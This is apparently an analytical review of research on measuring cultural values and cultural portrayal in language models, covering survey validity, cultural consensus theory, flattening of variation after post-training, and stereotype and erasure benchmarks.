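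Christian Welzel, one of the map's creators, thinks that strict invariance is the wrong standard. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue that much of the apparent problem is arithmetic, because scales have a top and a bottom and countries have different averages. For example, if half the people in a hypothetical country agree with each of two statements, the correlation between the statements can be as high as 1. In a country where 95% agree with one statement and 50% with the other, it cannot exceed 0.23, even if everyone understands both statements in the same way. Researchers using an invariance test could mistake this difference for a difference in meaning.

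In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel proposes judging an index by its "external linkages", meaning whether it correlates with the things it should. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, respond that several of the arguments against invariance testing are conceptually and statistically wrong. Part of the dispute is about what an index of values is. One view is that a single underlying condition produces all the indicators, as an illness produces symptoms. The other is that the index is a useful combination of different things, like a cost-of-living index, so the items need not correlate in the same way everywhere. Welzel's side prefers the second view. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel's side gives too little theoretical justification for this and ignores the difficulty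 of validating such an index.

Neither standard gives much support to using the survey on a model. Under the strict standard, Meyer and colleagues' positive correlations are strong evidence that the personality questionnaire works differently in models and people. Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers would have to validate any human test again before using it on a model. Under Welzel's standard, a national score can be useful because it correlates with other facts about the country, but those correlations don't carry over to a model's score. The model's score would need its own correlations with facts outside the survey, most relevantly with the model's behaviour.

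### Weak links to behaviour

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire with their choices in scenarios about matters such as careers and money. In both groups, stated values corresponded only weakly to choices. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites similar results from other teams. Shen and colleagues found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between a model's values and its ratings of matching actions. Kovač and colleagues found correlations below 0.3 between models' stated values and their behaviour in a donation task. The STONIC study compared models' questionnaire answers with what the same models wrote about concrete situations, and found a median rank correlation of 0.04.

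Noise may explain part of this weakness. If two measures each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 between them will appear as 0.3. Choosing between options in an imaginary scenario is also rather artificial behaviour.

People don't always act on their survey answers either, but their opinions still matter. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) gives the example of a man who says that men should do their fair share of housework and doesn't do his own, but votes for a party that agrees with him. A chatbot doesn't vote, so its survey answers are useful mainly if they indicate what it will tell its users, and so far they have indicated little about that.

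### Sampling more and relying on rankings

Some problems come from asking a model each question too few times. Many studies use greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. Chatbots more often sample from the probable tokens, so their answers vary. Libovický compared the two methods using 143 World Values Survey questions and four small open models. In all eight comparisons with American data, the average of the sampled answers was closer to the American average than the greedy answer was.

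The gap between greedy decoding and sampling was largest for Mistral 7B when it reasoned before answering. Its mean squared difference from Americans was 0.188 with greedy decoding and 0.022 with sampling. By the same measure, the United States and Britain differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. The model therefore looked further from Americans than Iranians are from Germans under greedy decoding, but roughly like another Western country under sampling. Estimates became stable after about 100 samples, while most earlier studies had used between 1 and 10. Part of the improvement with sampling is arithmetic, because it compares the model's average answer with the human average.

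A model can match a country's average answers without matching how people's answers to different questions correlate. For instance, people who want religion to have a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, across respondents for people and across repeated runs for models. The distance between two countries' sets of correlations was between 0.64 and 0.95, while the distance between a model and a country was between 1.1 and 2.1. For the version of Mistral that closely matched American averages, the distance was 1.62, and the model's answers were more tightly correlated than people's. Each run was a single conversation that included the model's earlier answers, which may have made its answers more consistent.

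*GYROval* relies on how models rank rather than on their scores. It consists of 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action, one of them more secular or more "emancipative" (favouring autonomy and equality over obedience). A model's score is the share of its answers that choose this option. The scenarios combine seven themes, such as family and work, with eight aspects of values and four roles, in which the model advises someone, acts as their agent, chooses on their behalf or judges another person's behaviour. Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models in English, then retested 11 of them in Russian and at another temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are.

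The scores depended heavily on the role. On average, models chose the secular or emancipative option 57% of the time as agents and 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour. The rankings were steadier. The table shows the average rank correlation between conditions, with the correlation expected for perfectly stable rankings in brackets. The expected correlation is below 1 for roles and themes because each role or theme has its own small set of scenarios.

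| What changed | Emancipative axis | Secular axis |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.65 (0.80) | 0.35 (0.56) |
| Theme | 0.59 (0.69) | 0.41 (0.44) |
| Language | 0.90 (1.00) | 0.79 (1.00) |
| Temperature | 0.97 (1.00) | 0.99 (1.00) |

The ranking was most dependable at the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes. Positions in the middle could change a lot. T-lite, a small Russian model, ranked anywhere from 4th to 19th on the emancipative axis depending on its role.

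A stable ranking can still come from response bias. A word-based check could identify the secular or emancipative option in 141 scenarios, and in 129 of them it was the second option. The main test never swapped the order, so a model that favoured second options would rank high in every role, theme and language. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge this risk and plan to test some models again with the order swapped. They found no substantial order effect in a pilot study, but its records lack the details needed to judge it. They also used only one prompt template, so the results do not show whether the rankings would hold under the changes in tone that affected the models Nguyen and Ahmad tested.

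*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tries to improve the questions themselves. The researchers collected 104 real requests to chatbots, advice columns and an online forum, and had GPT-4o write five different responses to each. People then rated how similar each response was to their own thoughts and filled in a Schwartz questionnaire. A response counts as a measure of security, for example, only if its ratings correlate at 0.3 or more with how much the raters value security. This is stricter than relying on what a text seems to express. When the researchers applied a similar check to samples from two older datasets, only 5% and 10% of the items matched their labels.

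Some of the new items probably passed by luck. Han and colleagues tested 520 responses against ten values, or 5,200 combinations, and 549 passed. With about 46 raters per response, roughly 4% of unrelated combinations would pass by chance, or about 220. Passing also shows only that an item works for people. The models still have to rate how similar each response is to their "own thoughts", and response bias could affect those ratings too.

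### Which survey claims survive

Human surveys are most defensible for testing a model's predictions about a named population, because researchers can compare those predictions with real answers and repeat them with different wordings. Researchers also have few alternatives to surveys since, as Jian and colleagues point out, no other source currently covers so many countries in a comparable form.

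The claim that models lean towards self-expression by default also still holds as a description of how they answer these questions. The result has been found in models from several countries and with more than one way of asking. *GYROval* adds some evidence that a few models differ from the rest, though a test with the answer options swapped could still overturn that finding.

The evidence does not support naming the country whose values a model shares, or ranking models whose scores are close together. It also does not support inferring from a survey how a model will advise someone like Adunni. Finding that out requires reading its advice.

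## Agreement and disagreement within a culture

The World Values Survey asks people how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) gives the average Kenyan answer as 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95. If every Kenyan had chosen 3 or 4, the standard deviation would be about 0.5, so many people must have answered far from the average. A model that answered 3 for every Kenyan would come close to the national mean but misrepresent a large part of the country.

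The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this problem by comparing whole distributions, but it takes one question at a time. Suppose that on every question, 30% of a town gives the minority answer. The town has one set of beliefs with scattered exceptions if these are different people each time, but it may have two sets if they are always the same people. The distribution for each question is identical in both cases, so a researcher has to compare each person's answers across many questions to tell them apart. Anthropologists have had a method for this since the 1980s.

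### Inferring a shared answer key

An anthropologist who asks villagers which diseases are contagious doesn't know the local answers or which villagers know them best. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both from the pattern of agreement among people's answers. Their method, cultural consensus theory (CCT), assumes that people who know a subject well tend to agree about it, while people who are guessing agree only by chance. Tennis players, for example, will give more similar answers to questions about tennis than other people.

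The theory makes three assumptions:

1. One set of culturally correct answers applies to everyone in the sample.
2. People answer independently of each other.
3. Each person has the same chance of knowing the answer to every question.

This chance is the person's competence, D. If a question has L options, two people i and j give the same answer with probability

P(match) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) ÷ L

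The first term covers cases in which both know the answer, and the second covers matches that involve guessing. Rearranging the formula gives the product of their competences from M, the share of questions on which they matched:

DᵢDⱼ = (L × M − 1) ÷ (L − 1)

Suppose three villagers answer a set of true-false questions. Ana and Ben match on 86% of them, Ana and Carla on 72.5%, and Ben and Carla on 70%. The products of each pair's competences are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Multiplying the two products that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives the square of her competence, 0.72 × 0.45 ÷ 0.40 = 0.81. Ana's competence is therefore 0.9, and the same method gives 0.8 for Ben and 0.5 for Carla. With more people there are more equations than unknowns, and factor analysis finds the competences that fit them best.

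A weighted vote then determines the answers. For true-false questions, each person's weight is the natural logarithm of (1 + D) ÷ (1 − D), which is 2.94 for Ana, 2.20 for Ben and 1.10 for Carla. If Ana calls a disease contagious and the other two disagree, they outvote her by 3.30 to 2.94, but the probability that they are right is only 59%. Two people with Carla's competence would lose to Ana because their combined weight would be 2.20.

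Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-false general-knowledge questions. Competence estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores, and the inferred answers were right for 39 questions. The other inferred answer was wrong because the method identifies what a group agrees on, whether or not it is true, and most students wrongly thought that an actor named Burton had played Spartacus.

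It can also show that a group has no shared answers. If the assumptions hold, the first factor should explain several times as much of the agreement as the next one, and everyone should have a positive value on it. When 24 people in a Guatemalan town sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%. When 23 people were asked which diseases need "hot" or "cold" medicines, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values. Romney and colleagues concluded that the townspeople had no coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold medicines, although many writers had assumed that Latin Americans share such beliefs.

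### Measuring how tightly a group agrees

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) adapted the theory to compare language models with World Values Survey respondents. Because survey answers lie on scales, the paper replaced the share of matching answers with the correlation between two people's answers across a set of questions. These correlations form an agreement matrix with one row and one column per person. The matrix's first eigenvector gives each person a weight, and together these weights capture as much of the agreement as a single factor can. The rescaled weights serve as competences, and the group's shared answer to each question is the average answer weighted by competence.

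Each factor also has an eigenvalue, λ, which measures how much of the variance it accounts for. The share explained by the first factor is

VE = λ₁ ÷ (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

If three people's answers all correlate with each other at 0.6, their correlation matrix has 1s on its diagonal and 0.6 everywhere else. Each row adds up to 2.2, which is the first eigenvalue, and the other two eigenvalues are 0.4 each. The first factor therefore explains 2.2 ÷ 3, or 73%, of the variance. For three models whose answers correlate at 0.95, it explains 2.9 ÷ 3, or 97%. Pothugunta and Lalor subtract the human share from the models' share and call the result the difference in variance. Here it is 0.23, so the models agree with each other more closely than the people do.

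If every pair of n respondents has the same correlation r, the share is r + (1 − r) ÷ n, so very small groups look more united than they are. The effect is small in Pothugunta and Lalor's study, which has 60 sets of model answers per country.

### Ten models answering for ten countries

Those 60 sets came from giving each of ten models, including GPT-4o, six prompts that asked in different ways how someone from a given country would answer. The study covers 12 topics and ten countries. Five have little ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, the Netherlands, Greece and Germany) and five have more (the United States, Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru).

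Pothugunta and Lalor report consensus consistency as well as the difference in variance. Consensus consistency is the share of questions on which the models' shared answer, rounded to a whole number, equals the people's. Three topics illustrate the patterns they found.

| Topic | Countries | Consensus consistency | Difference in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Less diverse | 0.88 | 0.121 |
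| | More diverse | 0.80 | 0.228 |
| Happiness and well-being | Less diverse | 0.36 | −0.305 |
| | More diverse | 0.44 | −0.031 |
| Science and technology | Less diverse | 0.48 | 0.150 |
| | More diverse | 0.36 | 0.202 |

On corruption, the models mostly gave the answers that people shared, but agreed on them more closely than people did, which Pothugunta and Lalor call consensus inflation. On happiness in the less diverse countries, the models agreed with each other much less than people did. On science, they agreed more than people did, but often on answers that differed from people's. Agreement among models is therefore poor evidence that they have described a country correctly.

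We can learn little about culture from the happiness result. The questions listed for this topic ask how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine, income or shelter, or felt unsafe from crime. These are facts about a household, so there is no shared answer for a competent member of the culture to know. Many people in Japan or Germany have probably never had any of these problems, and a correlation can't be calculated for someone who answers "never" to all five questions, because their answers don't vary.

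The science result also needs some caution because the questions use different scales. Two random answers match one time in ten on the ten-point scale used for science, but one time in four on the four-point scale used for corruption. Consensus consistency also gives no credit for a near miss, such as a 7 when people's shared answer was 8.

### What a high competence score means

When Pothugunta and Lalor analysed the models and people together, models had higher competence than the average person on some topics. They warn that this does not mean the models know the culture better. Competence measures closeness to the majority, so a model that always gave the most common answer would outscore nearly every citizen.

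People in a minority can get very low competence scores. In a group of ten, eight people might give answers that correlate at 0.6 with each other, while the other two correlate at 0.6 with each other but not at all with the eight. The first factor would then explain 52% of the variance and the second 16%, a ratio many researchers would accept as a sign of one culture. The two people in the minority would get a competence of zero, although they agree with each other as much as the majority do.

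If the same ten people were split five and five, two factors would each explain 34%. A weak first factor may therefore mean that a country has several cultures, but it can also mean that the country has no shared view at all, as with the hot and cold medicines.

Pothugunta and Lalor's version can miss a split because it ignores whether a person's weight is positive or negative. If half a country answers 1 wherever the other half answers 4, and 4 wherever the other half answers 1, every pair of people correlates at either 1 or −1, the first factor explains 100% of the variance, and everyone gets full competence. The country would appear to agree perfectly, with a "shared" answer of 2.5 that nobody gave. Romney and colleagues treat negative weights as a sign that the theory does not apply, so they would have noticed the problem.

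Later versions of the theory allow for several cultures. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) describes a model in which each person belongs to one of several groups, each with its own shared answers. The model also estimates each person's tendency to choose high or extreme numbers, so that this habit is less likely to be mistaken for a belief. Their *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through the Lens of Cultural Consensus Theory* (2024) applies a related model to 2,105 American adults' answers to 62 questions about AI. The model divided the respondents into four groups, of 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. One group was consistently more positive about AI than the others, and another was consistently more negative. An analysis that assumed a single American culture would have given most of the smaller groups low scores for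 knowledge of that culture.

The theory may also be unsuited to a values survey, because Romney and colleagues designed it for shared beliefs and excluded personal preferences. A villager can be wrong about which diseases the village considers contagious, but it is odd to call someone wrong about how important God is in their own life.

### A set of models is not a population

The survey asks people for their own views, while the prompts ask models how someone from the country would answer. Ten experts on Peru might all name the most common Peruvian answer, even if each could describe in detail how divided Peruvians are.

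Other differences between the two samples also make the models' answers look more alike. People misread questions and make slips, which lowers the correlations between their answers. The researchers set the models' temperature to 0, which removes most of the equivalent noise. The theory also requires the models to be independent, but five of the ten belong to the Qwen family, and each model appears six times.

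A positive difference in variance is therefore a good reason not to use these 60 responses as a stand-in for 60 citizens. It doesn't show that any one model would underestimate a country's disagreements if asked about them directly.

### How models flatten groups

Stronger evidence comes from studies that ask a model to imitate many different people. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 Americans. They covered 16 identities, such as Black women, millennials and people with impaired vision, and collected 100 responses per identity from each source. Most questions, such as those about immigration, called for a written answer. They measured flattening by counting distinct phrases and calculating how much the responses differed in meaning.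 The models' answers varied less than people's, even when a higher temperature made them more varied.

Wang and colleagues say that models erase differences within a group because learning to predict text rewards the more likely answer. This explanation is incomplete, because a model minimizes its prediction error in pre-training when its probabilities match the real frequencies, including those of rare answers.

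Ziaei's results point to post-training instead. Ziaei gave models short profiles of real World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries, asked them to predict each person's answers to six questions, and divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers. A ratio of 1 means that the predictions varied as much as the real answers. The table follows Llama 3.1 70B through the public stages of Tulu 3, a post-trained version of the model, and then through Ziaei's own training on survey answers. "WEIRD" here covers Australia, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States.

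| Stage | Exact answers predicted | Spread kept, WEIRD countries | Spread kept, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Trained on example responses | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Then trained on ranked responses | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Ranked-response version, trained on the survey | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

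The spread fell most when the model learned to imitate example responses, and it fell more for non-WEIRD countries than for WEIRD ones. Some of the original spread was probably noise, since untuned models often answer surveys almost at random, but the untuned model's answers were still closer to the human distributions than those of any other model in the main comparison. The smaller Qwen 3.5 9B showed hardly any gap between the two groups of countries.

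The survey-trained model was the most accurate, but its answers for Nigeria kept only 11% of the spread. Both it and GPT-4o answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents on the question about wife-beating.

Some narrowing of the spread is expected. A short profile can't settle how someone will answer, so even the best possible predictions would vary less than real people's answers. Ziaei estimates that such predictions would keep about 31% of the spread on average. Nigeria, Ethiopia (16%) and Kenya (25%) fall below that level, which suggests that the model did not use relevant information in the profiles. Sampling answers at a temperature of 1, instead of always taking the most probable one, raised the overall ratio only from 0.50 to 0.51, because the model had come to assign nearly all the probability to a single answer.

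Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found that training on survey answers can also reduce differences between countries. They trained six models on World Values Survey answers and scored how much the models' answers differed between personas from different countries. Real people's answers scored 37.9. The models' answers scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards. The models also chose the most common human answer more often than people do. All six had become better at matching individual respondents, so the accuracy score alone would not have revealed the lost variation.

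Asking a model for percentages may preserve more of the disagreement. When Ziaei had GPT-4o state a distribution of answers and then sampled from it, the spread on the wife-beating question returned, but accuracy fell by 12 percentage points. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because a simulation that includes dissenters will often assign the dissenting answer to the wrong person. That loss is acceptable for a researcher who wants to know how divided Kenyans are, but probably not for a chatbot predicting one Kenyan user's opinion.

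## Which cultures appear in a model's answers and how they are portrayed

Language models portray cultures when they answer everyday requests as well as when they predict survey answers. When a student asks for a description of Lagos, a traveller asks where to go for art, or a Boston novelist asks for a scene at a Yoruba wedding, the model portrays people to someone else. To judge these portrayals, researchers count which cultures appear in a model's answers and examine what the model associates with them.

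### Erasure and the unmarked default

Media scholars studied this problem in newspapers, film and television long before language models. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) borrows their concept of erasure and divides it into erasure by omission, which leaves a culture out, and erasure by simplification, which includes the culture but reduces it to a one-dimensional picture. The sociologist Gaye Tuchman called the effect on a community "symbolic annihilation". The novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie uses "single story" for the one account of a place that outsiders hear until they can hardly imagine another.

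The harm is symbolic because it can occur without anyone losing money or getting worse service. It changes how outsiders see a group, which can then affect how they treat it. (Some philosophers regard recognition as a form of justice for this reason.)

Linguists call an expression unmarked if it describes what people take to be normal, and marked if it needs an extra label. English speakers say "male nurse" because many of them assume that a nurse is a woman. Similarly, a writer who calls one family's meal "dinner" and another's "traditional Algerian cuisine" treats the first family as the default.

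### Which places a model names

The simplest test of omission is to ask questions that name no country and calculate the share of answers that mention each place. Qadri and colleagues did this with PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. They asked for city recommendations based on seven interests, with prompts such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?", and collected 280 answers. Southern Europe appeared in 49% of the answers, and Western Europe and Eastern Asia in 41% each. Eight of the world's 22 regions never appeared, including Western, Eastern and Central Africa. Even well-represented regions had large gaps, as every mention of Northern Europe was of London and 94% of mentions of Western Europe were of Paris.

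In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) ran a much larger test. They prepared 1,320 open questions, such as "What traditional dances exist?", and translated them into 24 languages. They told eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to choose a place themselves and answer briefly. Another model then identified the countries in each answer.

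Most mentions were of countries where the language of the question is official. The share varied by model, from 43% for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. It was 31% for questions in English and 83% for those in Assamese, a language of north-eastern India with much less text online than English. Mentioning these countries is often what a user wants. For example, someone who asks in Korean about school subjects probably has Korea in mind.

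Among the other countries, Japan came first in five models and tied with the United States in Gemini. The United States came first in GPT-4o mini and Command R.

The counting method exaggerates Japan's lead. It excludes mentions of a country in answers written in that country's own languages, so English answers add to Japan's total but not to that of the United States. English answers supplied 2,893 of Japan's 13,261 mentions. When only the 22 languages that are official in neither country are counted, Japan's lead over the United States falls from 39% to 18%. India loses even more mentions than the United States, because its total excludes answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Assamese. Japan is still prominent, with nearly as many mentions in the English answers as all the countries where English is official combined.

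People also favour some countries. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) compared people and models asked to pick a successful country and write about it. Among people, 47% chose an Asian country and 8% an African one. The models chose Asian countries 57% to 100% of the time, and only Gemini 1.5 ever chose an African country.

### How post-training narrows the choice

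Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also tried to find out when models start to favour a few countries. They counted the distinct countries that a model named, which they call diversity, and measured how evenly it spread its mentions. The usual formula for the second measure is

normalized entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ ÷ log n

where pᵢ is country i's share of the mentions and n is the number of countries. The result is 1 if every country gets an equal share. If one of four countries gets 70% of the mentions and the others 10% each, it is 0.68.

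A comparison of open models before and after post-training used only English. After post-training, entropy fell in seven of eight models, though more countries appeared in the answers of six of the eight. For another group, the OLMo models, the comparison could also include the stage after training on example responses.

| Model | Entropy: pre-training only | After example responses | Final model | Countries named: pre-training only | Final model |
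|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 102 | 158 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 88 | 161 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 114 | 124 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 114 | 127 |

The largest drop came from training on the example responses. Ziaei found that simulated survey answers lost most of their spread at the same stage. Some of the earlier evenness may be noise, as may some of the earlier spread in the survey answers.

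### What the right share would be

To call a country's share of mentions too high, researchers need a standard for what the share should be. If mentions were proportional to population, India would get about 18% of them and Iceland about one in 20,000. If all 193 members of the United Nations got equal shares, each would get about 0.5%, and each Icelander would count for several thousand times as much as each Indian. Researchers face the same choice between counting people and counting groups when they average scores over languages.

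Neither target accounts for the question or for who is asking it. India, the United States and Nigeria are good examples for a question about film industries, but only partly because of their populations. A model could match population shares exactly by drawing a country at random for each user, weighted by population, but most people in Seoul who asked about school subjects would get an answer about another country.

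Matching people's choices would not necessarily be fair either. Africa has almost a fifth of the world's population, and if only 8% of people think of an African country when asked for a successful one, the single story may be part of the reason. A share of mentions is therefore most useful for finding extreme cases, such as three African regions that never appear in 280 answers, and much less useful for deciding whether Japan should get 5% or 10%.

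### How models describe a culture

Qadri and colleagues also studied simplification by having PaLM, an older model, write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities and having annotators mark the themes in each one. Eight of the ten cities that scored highest on culture were Western, and nine of the ten that scored lowest were in Africa or Asia. African cities scored higher on economic themes than cities on any other continent.

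The model mentioned culture in 21% of its descriptions of African cities and the economy in 20%, so it did not describe them mainly in economic terms. But one of the five prompts asked specifically about the city's culture, and that prompt alone could account for nearly all of the 21%. If so, the model hardly ever brought up an African city's culture without being asked. An accurate description can also oversimplify. For example, one answer about Mogadishu was devoted to Somalia's civil war.

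Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *CULTURE-GEN*, looked for signs that models treat some cultures as exotic. They had GPT-4, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B complete short texts such as "My neighbor is Algerian. For dinner, my neighbor likes to eat", covering 110 countries and regions and eight topics, with 100 completions for each combination. They counted two kinds of marker. One was the word "traditional" or the name of the culture, and the other was an explanation in parentheses, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)". The metric is

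marked share = answers with a marker ÷ all answers

Nearly all of GPT-4's answers about clothing in African-Islamic countries and most parts of Asia contained the first kind of marker. Mistral's answers about English-speaking, Latin American and Nordic countries had the fewest markers across all topics.

Models call clothing from some regions "traditional" much more often than clothing from others. Some readers may find it useful to be told what harira is, and the prompt suggests an outsider's view because people seldom mention a neighbour's nationality when they share it, but neither point explains this difference.

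Li and colleagues also removed the nationality from the prompt to see which countries' food, music and clothes the models would describe by default. GPT-4's and Mistral's answers overlapped most with those for Western European, English-speaking and Nordic countries. This seems to contradict the results about Japan, which came from a different task. A model may treat Western life as ordinary when it describes an unnamed neighbour and still choose Japan when it has to give an example of a culture.

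### Counting the items linked to a culture

Another way to detect simplification is to count how many different dishes, songs or garments a model links to a culture. Li and colleagues called these items culture symbols and found large differences between regions. They relied on the models to link symbols to cultures because they wanted to study the models' own perceptions, so a high count can include mistakes. Mistral, for example, linked the Chinese practice of qi gong to Austria.

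They suggest that a culture's frequency in the training text influences the variety of its symbols, but their evidence is inconsistent. For exercise routines, the correlation was 0.35 in Mistral, −0.29 in Llama 2 and −0.18 in GPT-4. They also had to use a public imitation of Llama's training text because the developers had not released the originals.

Zhao and colleagues (2025) developed a broader set of metrics called MAKIEval. As Fernandez de Landa and colleagues describe it, MAKIEval covers 13 languages and links the cultural items in a model's answers to Wikidata, a public database. A dish then counts as the same item in every language. The framework has four metrics:

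- Granularity is how detailed the items are. "Egusi soup" is more detailed than "soup".
- Diversity is how wide a range of items the model mentions.
- Specificity is how far the items belong to that culture in particular.
- Consensus is how far answers in different languages contain the same items.

Consensus uses the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of items that two lists share by the number of different items in both lists together:

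J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Suppose a model is describing Nigerian food. In English it names jollof rice, suya, egusi soup and pounded yam, and in Yoruba it names jollof rice, pounded yam, àmàlà and ewédú. The lists share two of six distinct dishes, so the overlap is 0.33. This low score is not necessarily a fault, because àmàlà and ewédú are typical Yoruba dishes and a Yoruba speaker might prefer the second list. If the model named only jollof rice in both languages, the overlap would be a perfect 1, even though both answers would reduce Nigerian food to one dish.

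A developer who tried to maximize specificity could also produce a model that leaves out most of everyday life. Egusi soup, for example, scores higher than instant noodles, though many Nigerians eat both.

### How more mentions can mean more stereotypes

A change that makes a model omit a culture less often can also make its portrayal of that culture more simplistic. In the travel answers that Qadri and colleagues collected, Southern Asia appeared 9% of the time, mostly as Varanasi, a Hindu pilgrimage site. It was well represented only when the user wanted a spiritual journey. Forty of the 280 answers were about spiritual journeys. If a developer made the model recommend Varanasi in all forty, Southern Asia's share would rise to at least 14%, but travellers would be even less likely to hear about its art or architecture.

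Varanasi is a place of pilgrimage, so each of those answers could be reasonable, but repetition can turn even a fact into a stereotype. A simple safeguard would be to report both a region's share of the answers and the number of interests for which it appears.

### Testing for stereotypes that people recognize

A test for stereotypes needs a list of them, and English-speaking researchers are unlikely to know those of other societies. For *SHADES*, Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues (2025) therefore recruited 43 native and fluent speakers of 16 languages. Following the philosopher Hilary Putnam, they defined a stereotype as a conventional, often malicious and possibly very inaccurate idea of what some kind of person is like. The speakers wrote down stereotypes they knew from places where they had lived, translated each other's contributions and noted where people would recognize them. This produced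 304 stereotypes from 37 regions. Some are mild, such as "kids are pure at heart", which a Hindi speaker contributed and people recognize in over 30 regions.

The dataset also has 443 contrasting statements that are not known stereotypes. For example, "Girls like blue" is the contrast to "Boys like blue". Researchers can compare the probabilities of the two sentences, much as Yahia and colleagues did:

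preference = log P(stereotype) − log P(contrast)

A positive number means the model favours the stereotype. Mitchell and colleagues tested 13 models and found stereotypes across models and languages, though the bias was much stronger in some than in others.

Grammar makes such comparisons difficult. The French word for "nice" changes when a sentence is about men instead of women, so the two sentences differ in more than the group they describe. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) required statements in which only the group changes, so it could use 158 to 194 of the 304, depending on the language. It excluded "Working women can't be good mothers", for instance, because replacing "women" with "men" would also require changing "mothers" to "fathers".

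*SHADES* covers many stereotypes about groups within a society, and those about gender were by far the most widely shared, so a model could do well on the test and still caricature a whole country. Nigeria is not among the 37 regions it covers.

A model's score on single sentences may not predict what it writes in a story. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 89,253 outputs about 18 occupations from 12 models, in English, French and Chinese. Their stereotype score is the probability that a model gives a worker the gender people associate with the job, minus the probability that it gives the other gender. In English, the score was 0.5 to 0.8 when the models chose from a list of words, 0.1 to 0.4 in stories and about 0 in news reports. In Chinese, the scores were similar across the three tasks.

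Portrayals can differ even when the counts are balanced. In two of the stories, a girl and a boy both dream of becoming a lawyer, but the girl holds a trial in her treehouse with a wooden spoon for a gavel, while the boy holds his at a school career day. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) likewise notes that models can pass explicit tests and still keep biased associations.

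*StereoTales* (2026) looked for such associations in open-ended stories from 23 models in 10 languages and identified 1,580 links between personal characteristics. But all 247 people who rated the links were from the United Kingdom, so people elsewhere may rate them differently.

### Comparing portrayals with what people consider important

Another approach is to ask people what a portrayal of their culture should include. In *Cultural Authenticity*, MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) used a survey in which people in nine countries named the "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" they considered most important. A model sorted the free-text answers into categories. The table shows each category's percentage of all labels for five of the countries, and the average for all nine.

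| Category | Brazil | France | India | Japan | South Korea | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and physical spaces | 31.7 | 35.7 | 48.4 | 55.6 | 44.0 | 45.2 |
| Customs | 18.3 | 10.0 | 15.8 | 11.9 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
| Cuisine | 10.8 | 14.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Values, norms and beliefs | 11.6 | 5.3 | 9.1 | 6.3 | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| Communication | 3.2 | 10.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 13.7 | 6.2 |

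The researchers then collected 425 descriptions of each country from each of three models, recorded which categories appeared in each, and calculated the same percentages. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people's answers for six countries, and GPT-4o came closest for France, Italy and Mexico. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to match people's answers less closely for countries culturally further from the United States, but nine countries are too few to establish this firmly.

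The three models' errors were almost identical, with correlations of about 0.97. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues interpret this as a systemic bias from similar training data. They compare it to the "tourist gaze", sociologist John Urry's term for how outsiders focus on the exotic and overlook ordinary social life.

The high correlation may be mostly a product of the method. The researchers recorded only whether a description mentioned a category, not how much it said about it. A model that mentioned all eleven categories in every description would get about 9% for each. For Japan, that would be 46.5 points below the survey result for architecture and above the survey results for most other categories. Any other model with equally complete descriptions would have the same errors, whatever its training data, because the researchers subtract the same survey results from nearly the same numbers.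 The paper describes the models' answers as balanced and encyclopedic, which is consistent with this explanation.

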